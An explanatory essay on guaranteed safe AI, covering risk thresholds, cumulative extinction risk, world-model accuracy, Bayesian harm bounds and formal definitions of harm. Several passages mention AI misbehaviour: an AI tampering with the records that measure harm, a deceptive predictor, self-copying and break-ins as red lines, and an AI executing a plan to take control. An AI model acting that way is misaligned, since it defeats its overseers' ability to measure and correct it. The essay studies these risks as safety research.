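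AI companies mostly avoid setting an acceptable probability of harm. They use capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead state how likely and how severe a harm may be. OpenAI's first safety framework rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas, including cybersecurity and autonomy, and used each model's highest rating as its overall score. OpenAI called its limits risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because they did not include the likelihood of harm.

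Capabilities are easier to test than risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The amount of computing used in training is even easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. The EU's AI Act uses it in roughly this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

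They recommend using a risk threshold to choose the capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. It estimates that ten groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that a model with a certain skill would raise each group's chance of success by one in 20,000. The added risk is then about one in 2,000 per year, five times the limit. The company can treat that skill as its capability threshold and release a model that has it only with safeguards that remove at least four-fifths of the added risk.

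Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate experts about each step leading to an attack, so that no single expert controls the total. Because the estimates are so unreliable, though, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own risk estimates, because the model is very useful or because the company distrusts the estimates. That may be sensible, but a risk threshold doesn't bound the risk if the company can set it aside.

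At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and kept the option of defining them by capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on capabilities. They may add risk estimates, and they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk itself, not just capabilities, but in words such as "low". None of these sets a maximum probability of extinction.

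### When many developers each take a small risk

A low limit on the risk from each release can still allow a high total risk. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, the probability of extinction would exceed 50%.

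The simplest approach is to set one limit on the total risk from all models, like the combined limit for rocket launches. If the limit is a one in 100 million chance of existential catastrophe per year and 1,000 models share it equally, each model is allowed a one in 100 billion chance per year. The total risk then stays within the limit whether or not the models' risks are independent.

This may be stricter than necessary. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, safe releases are evidence that it isn't, and the risks don't simply add up. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the safety record of older models is only limited evidence that new ones are safe. A shared risk budget also needs somebody to divide it up and refuse developers once it runs out, and no international body has that power over AI.

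### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would say no. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking, all eight billion of them. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a similar warning from Russell that the companies are gambling with humanity's future.

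The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for deciding whether an existential risk is acceptable. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely but that more work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test anyway, without consulting outsiders.

Medicine's rule of informed consent can't simply be extended to everyone, because a single refusal would block any project with worldwide effects if each person had a veto, and without one some people would bear a risk they had rejected. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the population, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

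Nuclear regulation offers an example of a public process for setting acceptable risk. According to the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), the agency held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, invited written comments, and then spent two years evaluating its goals. But the NRC was setting limits for one country, and its goals for the public cover people who live no more than 50 miles from a plant. A limit on extinction risk would apply to people who can't vote in the country that sets it, and to people who haven't been born.

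ARIA also wants the people affected to choose the level of risk. It planned to fund social scientists to develop ways for groups with conflicting interests to deliberate, bargain over numerical limits and decide whether a system should be deployed. In the 2026 version of the plan, Ammann still treats this as an open problem and hopes for specifications close to what the public would endorse on reflection. Such specifications seem achievable for an electricity grid, whose customers a regulator can identify and consult, but extinction would affect everyone.

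Everyone imposes minute risks on everyone else without permission, as in the street-crossing example, so permission matters only above some level of risk. Some people would conclude that nobody, including the companies, has the authority to accept an existential risk on humanity's behalf, and so nobody should take one. That principle can apply only above the same level, which somebody still has to choose. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose it, and add that developers already do so implicitly whenever they release a model.

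### Whether anyone can tell if a limit has been met

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen himself is much more worried about people using AI to hurt each other. These estimates are personal judgements, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because people don't understand how these systems work.

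Some risk estimates exceed some limits by so much that a precise figure isn't needed to compare them. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times the limit. This argument doesn't work against someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, though that person can't measure the risk either.

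Russell and Häggström both put the burden of proof on developers. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that when companies complain that nobody can make high-confidence statements about their systems, they created that problem by choosing the technology. He imagined an aviation industry that had bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the regulator objected that the birds kept eating passengers or dropping them in the sea, the breeders lobbied to abolish the regulations.

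Because "safe" is hard to define, Russell would start with red lines, plainly unacceptable actions such as an AI copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A developer would have to show with high confidence that its system won't cross them. This makes the harm much easier to specify, but someone would still have to put a number on "high confidence", and an AI might cause a catastrophe without crossing any of the lines.

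Showing that a system meets a very low risk limit is harder than choosing the limit, because the possibility that the safety argument is flawed adds to the risk. In the earlier example of a report with a possible flaw, this possibility alone added one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit.

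## Whether a model of the world can be accurate enough

A proof about an AI's effects is most likely to be flawed in its world model. The grid example used a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues to account for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Even a tiny ε makes this bound low when n is large enough.

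### How small the error has to be

If ε is one in a million and the AI takes a million steps, the guarantee is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

or only about 37%. A grid controller that makes a decision every five minutes would need nine and a half years to take a million steps, but a system that acts every second would need less than twelve days. The other 63% isn't a forecast of disaster, because most errors in a model do no harm. But the proof covers only what happens while the model is right, so a bound has to count every error as a possible disaster.

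To keep the total risk over a million steps to one in a million, ε would have to be about one in a trillion. Testing can't practically show this, because by the rule of three, engineers would have to compare the model with reality three trillion times and never find a mismatch. At one comparison every five minutes, a single grid would need about 28 million years. A million identical grids could do it in 28 years, but they would be running without the guarantee until then.

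The formula treats each step as a new chance for the model to fail, but many errors are there from the start. If the engineers left out a whole type of accident, the model is wrong however many steps the AI takes. The chance that they made such a mistake would also have to be below one in a million, and nobody has a record of millions of comparable models from which to calculate it.

Engineers can make a model more reliable by making its predictions less specific. A model that predicts tomorrow's peak electricity demand to within 1% will often be wrong. A range from zero to the most that the wires can carry will almost always contain the actual peak, but it is much less useful for proving that the power will stay on.

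### From no model to basic physics

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if someone built it. The grid examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for an electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller trained on past records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state |
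| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against human-made ones | AI-written models that give enough weight to engineers' own equations |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | The same models after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of basic physical laws | Equations for power lines derived from electromagnetism |
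| 5 | None, because the requirement holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders more than 500 megawatts |

Level 0 can't count as guaranteed safe AI, because the definition requires a world model. Level 1 is hard to reconcile with the further requirement that people be able to audit the model or monitor it in use. All the methods Dalrymple and his co-authors discuss for building models are meant to reach level 2 or higher.

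Level 5 would be the safest, but very few useful requirements can be met in every possible world. A controller can stay within a 500-megawatt limit whatever happens outside the computer, but it cannot keep a city supplied if all the power lines have melted.

At level 4, a "sound" simplification may include events that physics forbids, but it can't leave out any that physics allows. When a system changes from an exact state according to the laws of physics, the simplified description of the result must be among the outcomes that the simplified model allows from the same starting point. A proof that covers every outcome in the simplified model therefore covers every real one too.

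One system can use models of differing rigor, such as a very rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a guarantee about harm to those people still depends on the looser model.

Machine learning makes the lower levels easier to reach, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe. An error in an observation, in the system's memory or in the predicted effect of an action can lead to an unsafe decision and persist when the model updates. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a model may predict plausible observations without being precise enough for safe decisions. For example, a simulated street can look realistic but place a cyclist half a metre from where the real one would be.

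### Is everyday physics complete enough?

Level 4 needs basic physics that is both complete and usable. In a 2024 online exchange about Dickson's case against guarantees, Omohundro drew on the physicist Sean Carroll to reply that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together form a complete set of laws for everyday life. They might fail near black holes, in the early universe or at energies above about 10^11 electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

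Oliver Habryka, who took part in the exchange, offered to bet against this. His more important objection was that engineers don't derive their models from basic laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, fill the gaps with measurements, and build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model. He argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea what forms of ice appear under pressure. He expected formal verification to fail because of this gap between basic laws and working models.

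Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended the completeness of the known laws of physics. Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in 100 million, and experiments show that the charges of the proton and electron cancel to about one part in 10^21. A new force that affected a glass of water but none of these measurements would be very hard to invent. Byrnes thinks a computer with unlimited power could calculate water's freezing point from the known laws alone, but no real computer can. By his account, supercomputers could handle about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus this way, but an oxygen nucleus has 16. He added that he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

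Byrnes makes the stronger case about the laws of physics, and Habryka makes the stronger case about how people apply them. An undiscovered force is very unlikely to invalidate a proof about a power station. Errors are much more likely to come from an approximation used outside its proper range, a badly measured material property, or a part left out of the model. Knowing basic physics precisely does not make these errors less common.

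Even a model with perfect physical laws needs accurate starting conditions to make a forecast. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. For living things, few of these measurements exist. Dickson pointed out that Google's researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that rate would take about a billion terabytes. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

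Omohundro's best answer was that a proof doesn't need a simulation. The total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring stays constant, so the weight can never move beyond a certain distance, however long it swings. Engineers could design systems to have similarly simple limits. But nobody knows of a similar quantity that would show whether a conversation will start a riot. Omohundro accepts that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and wants to prove that it stays within set limits.

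Omohundro also wants to avoid the hardest modelling problems. To prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, someone would have to model its effects on the human body. He would instead build a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences an authority has signed. The proof then needs a model of a machine and a digital signature, which is much more realistic. But it guarantees only that the authority approved the sequence, so the machine would still make a dangerous virus if the authority approved it by mistake.

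Verification already works in some narrow physical settings. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. Aircraft move in well-understood ways, and the system gives only a few kinds of instruction. But the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed the aircraft responded correctly and had no mechanical faults.

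Assumptions of that sort are more dangerous when somebody is trying to break them. Omohundro noted that engineers' design rules produce bridges that last for centuries. Habryka replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that he could easily follow them and still design one that collapsed. Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, is a real example. In the usual model of a memory chip, reading one cell never changes another. A Rowhammer program reads the same cells over and over until electrical interference flips bits nearby, and attackers have used this to steal secret keys. A proof based on the usual model would not have ruled out the attack, because the attack depends on physics that the model leaves out.

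A more detailed model is not always better. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Another participant in the exchange asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures and said the aim should be to bound their probability. But for most of a ship's parts, that probability comes from records of past failures, so the bound can't be more reliable than those records.

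### What it costs to allow for the unknown

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker wherever the model is less reliable. This stops engineers from claiming too much, but it doesn't make the risk small. If engineers allow a 0.1% chance that the model leaves out something important, they can't guarantee a risk below about 0.1%, however strong the proof, because they have no grounds for assuming the missing part is harmless. They could assign a smaller chance, but then the bound depends on their guess.

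People are especially hard to model, and an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible. Dalrymple and his co-authors remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest treating what each person might do as Knightian uncertainty, without trying to predict it, as the grid model did with customers' response to a new tariff.

The method works well if the system can stay safe whatever people do, but otherwise it can make the system useless. For example, a self-driving car may pass people on a pavement, any of whom might step into the road two metres ahead. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling below about 19 kilometres per hour. To prove that it never hits anyone, its designers would have to keep it below that speed whenever it passes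 a pedestrian. Human drivers go faster because they expect people not to step out.

The problem is worse for an AI that gives advice. If the model allows every possible human reaction, it includes a reader who turns a harmless chemistry lesson into a weapon, and a president who starts a nuclear war if and only if the AI answers a question about the weather. Measuring only the harm that the AI adds doesn't help, because the president's war would count as added harm. No answer could pass unless the designers excluded absurd reactions, and that would require a claim about how people behave, which the method was supposed to avoid.

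Shortening the period that a proof covers gives the model less time to go wrong. But as the grid example showed, renewing a proof every day doesn't reduce the yearly risk unless people use the renewals to correct the model. A proof that covers a short period can also miss slow harms. If the specification counts only deaths in the next 24 hours, releasing a virus that takes a week to kill would satisfy it. The designers could require the system to end each day in a state from which no disaster will follow, but recognising such a state requires a model of the following weeks.

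Dalrymple and his co-authors also want people to monitor the model while the system runs. That works when a departure from the model is visible and leaves time to act, like the sudden rise in demand in the grid example. But monitoring can't check the probabilities of rare events. Suppose the model gives a disaster a one in a trillion chance per step, and the true chance is one in a million. The measurements will look the same under both figures until the disaster happens, which on average takes a million steps.

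These measures are still worth using. Together they could support a strong guarantee for a machine with simple physics, few interactions with people and a safe way to stop, but not for an AI that talks to millions of people.

### Does a dangerous AI imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably carries out a complicated plan to take control. It could do that only if it could predict the results of its actions. So if AI can be that dangerous, they conclude, people can build sufficiently accurate world models.

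*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives this argument some support. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment. It also shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices. For example, a robot might have some unknown probability of opening a stiff door on each attempt. A researcher could let it choose between two goals, succeeding at most 60 times in 100 attempts or succeeding more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the likelier one. Repeating this with thresholds other than 60 shows where its choice switches, which reveals the probability it is acting on.

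If the true probability of some result is P, the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a 50% chance, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 10% estimates the probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. For a one-in-a-million outcome, the same formula allows an error of about 150 in a million, or 150 times the true probability. To guarantee an error no larger than the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals with more than two million steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events, but a safety proof depends on those events.

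The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Extinction violates the last assumption because it is irreversible.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the conclusion further. They argue that realistic agents are not good at everything, so their knowledge of the world comes in pieces. They prove that an imperfect agent that always takes the same action in the same state will fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They also show how to certify individual pieces. With goals of 100 steps and a failure rate of 1%, a certified probability is within about 0.8 percentage points of the true value. Outside the certified pieces, any model that fits the agent's behaviour must differ significantly from reality. The certification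 procedure takes the true probability as an input, so someone has to measure it first.

An AI planning a catastrophe needs to understand only the parts of the world that its plan depends on, and it can adjust the plan as it goes. A proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, including accidents. Even if the AI has an excellent model of the world, people may not be able to extract it in a form they can audit, or may get it only after they have built the dangerous AI. An AI's ability to plan a catastrophe would show that the world is partly predictable, but not that anyone will have a model good enough for a proof in time.

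Dalrymple and his co-authors add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down. But they accept that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, presumably nobody can ensure that the requirement is met by other means either. The sceptics already believe that nobody can ensure this.

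### Bounding harm with many theories

An AI could consider every theory that fits the evidence, rather than relying on one model, and pay special attention to the pessimistic ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematical bounds from this idea. The paper compares the approach to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that person, but if even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, the member with the correct theory must think so too.

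Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method gives each one a prior weight, which is its plausibility before the evidence. It multiplies each prior weight by how well the theory predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to one. These are the posterior weights. The verifier ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

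The choice of α can change the answer enormously. In this invented example, an AI is considering one action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 in a million |
| B | 29% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 2 |

Averaging the theories by weight gives a risk of about 0.5%. The verifier drops theory C when α is 5%, which gives a bound of 0.1%, but keeps it when α is 0.5%, which gives a bound of 50%.

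The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, even if conditions change over time, if α is less than δ × w, where w is the prior weight of the correct theory. But nobody knows w. Suppose it is one in a billion, which might be generous for a complete theory of the world, and the acceptable chance of error is one in a million. Then α has to be below 10^−15, and a theory with a tiny share of the weight can be enough to block an action.

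The main assumption is that w is more than zero, which means that the correct theory is on the list. This is a milder form of the problem of an incomplete world model. A long list of theories is less likely to miss the truth than a single theory, but if they all leave out the same danger, even the most pessimistic of them can be too optimistic. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to work with partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

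One test of the method used a simple game with ten slot machines. An AI played up to 25 rounds and learned which machines paid best, but a payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. The AI had 1,024 theories about the payouts, and one of them was always correct, so the method's main assumption held by design. Over 10,000 games, the most cautious settings prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the AI earned little. The least cautious settings rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as averaging the theories.

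Small risks also added up. When the limit was a 10% chance of explosion per action, even a safeguard that used the correct theory allowed many explosions. An AI that took a 10% risk in all 25 rounds would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Evidence can't always distinguish a good theory from a dangerous one. One theory might predict when people are harmed, while another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours the right one. Their predictions differ only if someone, perhaps the AI, tampers with the records. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, but this helps only if the correct theory also treats tampering as harmful.

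The newest bound deals with a different danger, that the AI making the predictions might itself be deceptive. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses its predictions to block any answer that would raise the odds of harm too much. They prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most

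C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is sound, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that R isn't small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is. To illustrate why they expect R to be tiny, they describe a mental-health chatbot that could cause a mass tragedy only if the predictor made 10,000 separate mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000.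 They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If the mistakes aren't independent, one shared failure, such as not recognising emotional manipulation, might cause all 10,000 at once, and the chance of making them all could be as high as 1%.

The 2026 result measures safety against the best conclusions anyone could draw from the available data, not against the truth. This is its most important limit on the question of world-model accuracy, since it leaves out mistakes caused by too little data. The result also depends on the assumption that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. *AI Safety* (2026) would therefore use such a predictor as one of several safeguards, alongside independent checks. The data also may not contain enough information to reveal the relevant dangers, which Bengio and his co-authors call a "credible question not settled by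 our theorems". In that case, a predictor could draw every conclusion correctly and still approve an action that causes a catastrophe.

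## Whether harm can be written as a formal specification

Even with a perfect model of the world, a proof shows only that software meets the stated requirement, which may be incomplete. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for software that sorts a list of patients by age, and requires only that the output be in order of age. A program that deletes every patient from the list meets this requirement, because an empty list is always in order. The proof would be valid, but the hospital forgot to require that the output contain the same patients as the input.

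That mistake is easy to find and fix, but finding everything missing from a requirement such as "do no harm" is much harder. The chance that the specification leaves out a harm was one of the five risks in the hypothetical sum, and a stronger proof does not reduce it.

### Effects inside and outside a program

Requirements are easiest to write when they concern only what a program itself does. For example, a controller may be required never to run two motors against each other. This requirement involves two signals that the program sends, so a verifier can check every way the program could send them.

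In the 2024 online exchange about Dickson's case against guarantees, one programmer compared this with a requirement that a program cause no damage anywhere else. Suppose a database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered fault that a certain series of ordinary, legitimate requests triggers. To prove that a program will never send such a series, the verifier would need the code of every system the program might contact. A rule against contacting anything would avoid the problem but make most programs useless. Servers are the easy case, because they follow exact rules and an engineer can copy one down to the last bit, which nobody can do with a human body.

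Omohundro said in the same exchange that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. Under that approach, the owner of the server would prove that no series of requests can break it. A requirement about one program is much more realistic than one about the whole internet. But the approach protects only the systems whose owners have proved this, and it doesn't protect people from bad advice, because they can't be redesigned to withstand it.

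Dalrymple and colleagues use chatbot advice as an example of something hard to specify, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world and the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases, and even a perfect reading of the chatbot's beliefs would not settle some of those disagreements.

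### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort specifications into eight levels by how much safety each would provide if someone made it work. The examples in this table, for a robot that looks after an elderly person at home, are only illustrations.

| Level | Specification | Example for a home-care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The makers train the robot without stating a safety requirement |
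| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe | Nurses watch the robot and rate it |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody understands | "Don't hurt the resident" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The arm never pushes with more than a set force |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | The robot never leaves the resident in distress, and a network detects distress |
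| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people check | Thousands of AI-written rules about medicines, falls and hot water |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Experts define every kind of harm the robot might do |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context | The robot's makers never have to add or change a rule |

Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a drone within a safe region. A Level 4 specification covers more, but its guarantee depends on the neural network. If the network mistakes an injured resident's silence for sleep, the robot can satisfy the formal rule while she lies on the floor. A Level 7 specification may be impossible even in principle, because people want incompatible things.

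The ranking leaves out how likely each approach is to succeed. A sound limit on the force of the robot's arm could protect people better than a failed attempt to define every harm. But it protects them only from the arm, whereas a bound on catastrophic risk has to cover every way the AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Defining harm by comparison

A comprehensive specification needs a definition of harm. A common definition in philosophy is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but this has some strange results. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. It also fails when a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this definition the drone did not harm them.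 The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that people should replace it with concepts that avoid such problems.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to rescue it. Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which cites this work as a possible basis for specifications. They start with a causal model, a set of equations for how events affect each other, and give each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. They also set a default, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An act harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

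- The person ends up below the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed. One such fact is that the rebels did not kill the refugees, who were already dead. With that held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone caused their deaths. The golf clubs are not a problem either, because Robin had no reason to expect them and is not below his default.

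In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how much harm an act does. If the actual outcome is worth u to the person, the better outcome is worth v and the default is d, the harm is

max(0, min(d, v) − u),

using whichever alternative gives the largest answer.

Their simplest case is a restaurant tip. Alice's bill is $100, the custom is to tip 20%, and a tip's value to the waiter is its size in dollars divided by 100. The default is therefore 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and can't tip any other way. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, the harm is zero, because she could not have done better. If she had $30 and left $1, the harm would be 0.19. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default is zero, and she could leave nothing without harming anyone.

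### When the comparison is in dispute

Harm is easy to calculate once people agree on the default and the alternatives, but often they don't. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, even though 20% of patients die with either treatment.

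In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare each action with a default, which here is no treatment. Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of those would have died without it, so it harms 10% of all patients.

Beckers and colleagues compare all the options with each other and take a cure as the default. By this measure, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, since it kills them before the disease could. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die but would have been cured by Treatment 2. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, these are 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients given Treatment 1.

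| Choice | Patients who die | Harmed, with no treatment as the default action | Harmed, with a cure as the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

(The 46% comes from applying the same method to the last option.)

Treatment 1 is better under both definitions, and doctors prefer it too. But if a specification allowed at most 12% of patients to be harmed, both treatments would pass under one definition and neither would pass under the other. Nobody can prove which definition the specification should use.

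Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that lets half its patients die has harmed nobody. *Counterfactual harm* makes the opposing objection that an act can cause someone to fall below the default without being what people would call harmful. Most people would say, for example, that Treatment 1 failed to help the patients who died, not that it harmed 16% of everyone who took it.

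Dalrymple's draft specification for ARIA also uses inaction as its comparison. That makes sense for a gatekeeper, whose only purpose is to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe. But the comparison becomes unclear once people depend on the AI. If the controller of an electricity grid does nothing, the power stations might keep their last settings, shut down, or switch to a backup controller. The amount of harm the AI adds depends on which of these counts as inaction.

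Whether a harm counts as justified can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The manufacturer allows ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the model's only alternative is to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely, the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved safely. Adding that option to the model removes the manufacturer's justification. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly what the two sides disagree about, not to settle the dispute. This would be useful in a court case after a crash, but a verifier needs the dispute settled before the car drives.

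Adding up small chances of harm is also difficult. Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes ignore or exaggerate tiny probabilities, and they allow a formula to do the same. In one of their examples, giving zero weight to a one in two million chance of a fatal crash explains why people prefer faster cars. A specification for catastrophic risk can't ignore a chance that small, because the same chance of killing everyone means thousands of expected deaths.

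These definitions are better than leaving "harm" undefined because they require people to state their assumptions, and they work well for small models with a few known options. But they take the default, the alternatives and the value of each outcome as inputs, and those are the hardest parts to agree on when the harm is to a whole society.

### The DNA synthesiser

The two sides have argued most about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro would not allow these machines to run without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one version of the specification, which would reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health and accept those that would benefit people. An AI would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

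In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a new genetic sequence won't harm the human body would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists still don't know what much of the body's genetic material does. He adds that the proof would require quantum chemistry far beyond what is possible today.

He is right about this version of the proposal. Even a better understanding of biology would not be enough, because whether a sequence "could be used" to cause harm depends partly on what its buyer knows and intends. The same order might be safe if it goes to a vaccine laboratory and dangerous if it goes to a terrorist.

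A narrower proposal avoids most of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues also list, among the easier tasks, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its makers would choose a fixed screening rule and prove that the machine never makes anything the rule rejects. This is a requirement on the machine's own behaviour, like the one about the motors. Omohundro's synthesiser works the same way, but its rule requires an authority's signature.

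The proof would show that the machine always applies the rule, not that the rule is good enough. If a dangerous order has a 1% chance of avoiding the check and a 5% chance of passing it, the chance that the machine fills the order is at most 6%. A perfect proof that nobody can avoid the check lowers that limit to 5%. The proof may help more against a determined attacker, who could otherwise use the same way around the check every time. But that attacker could also look for dangerous orders that the rule accepts, which the proof would not prevent.

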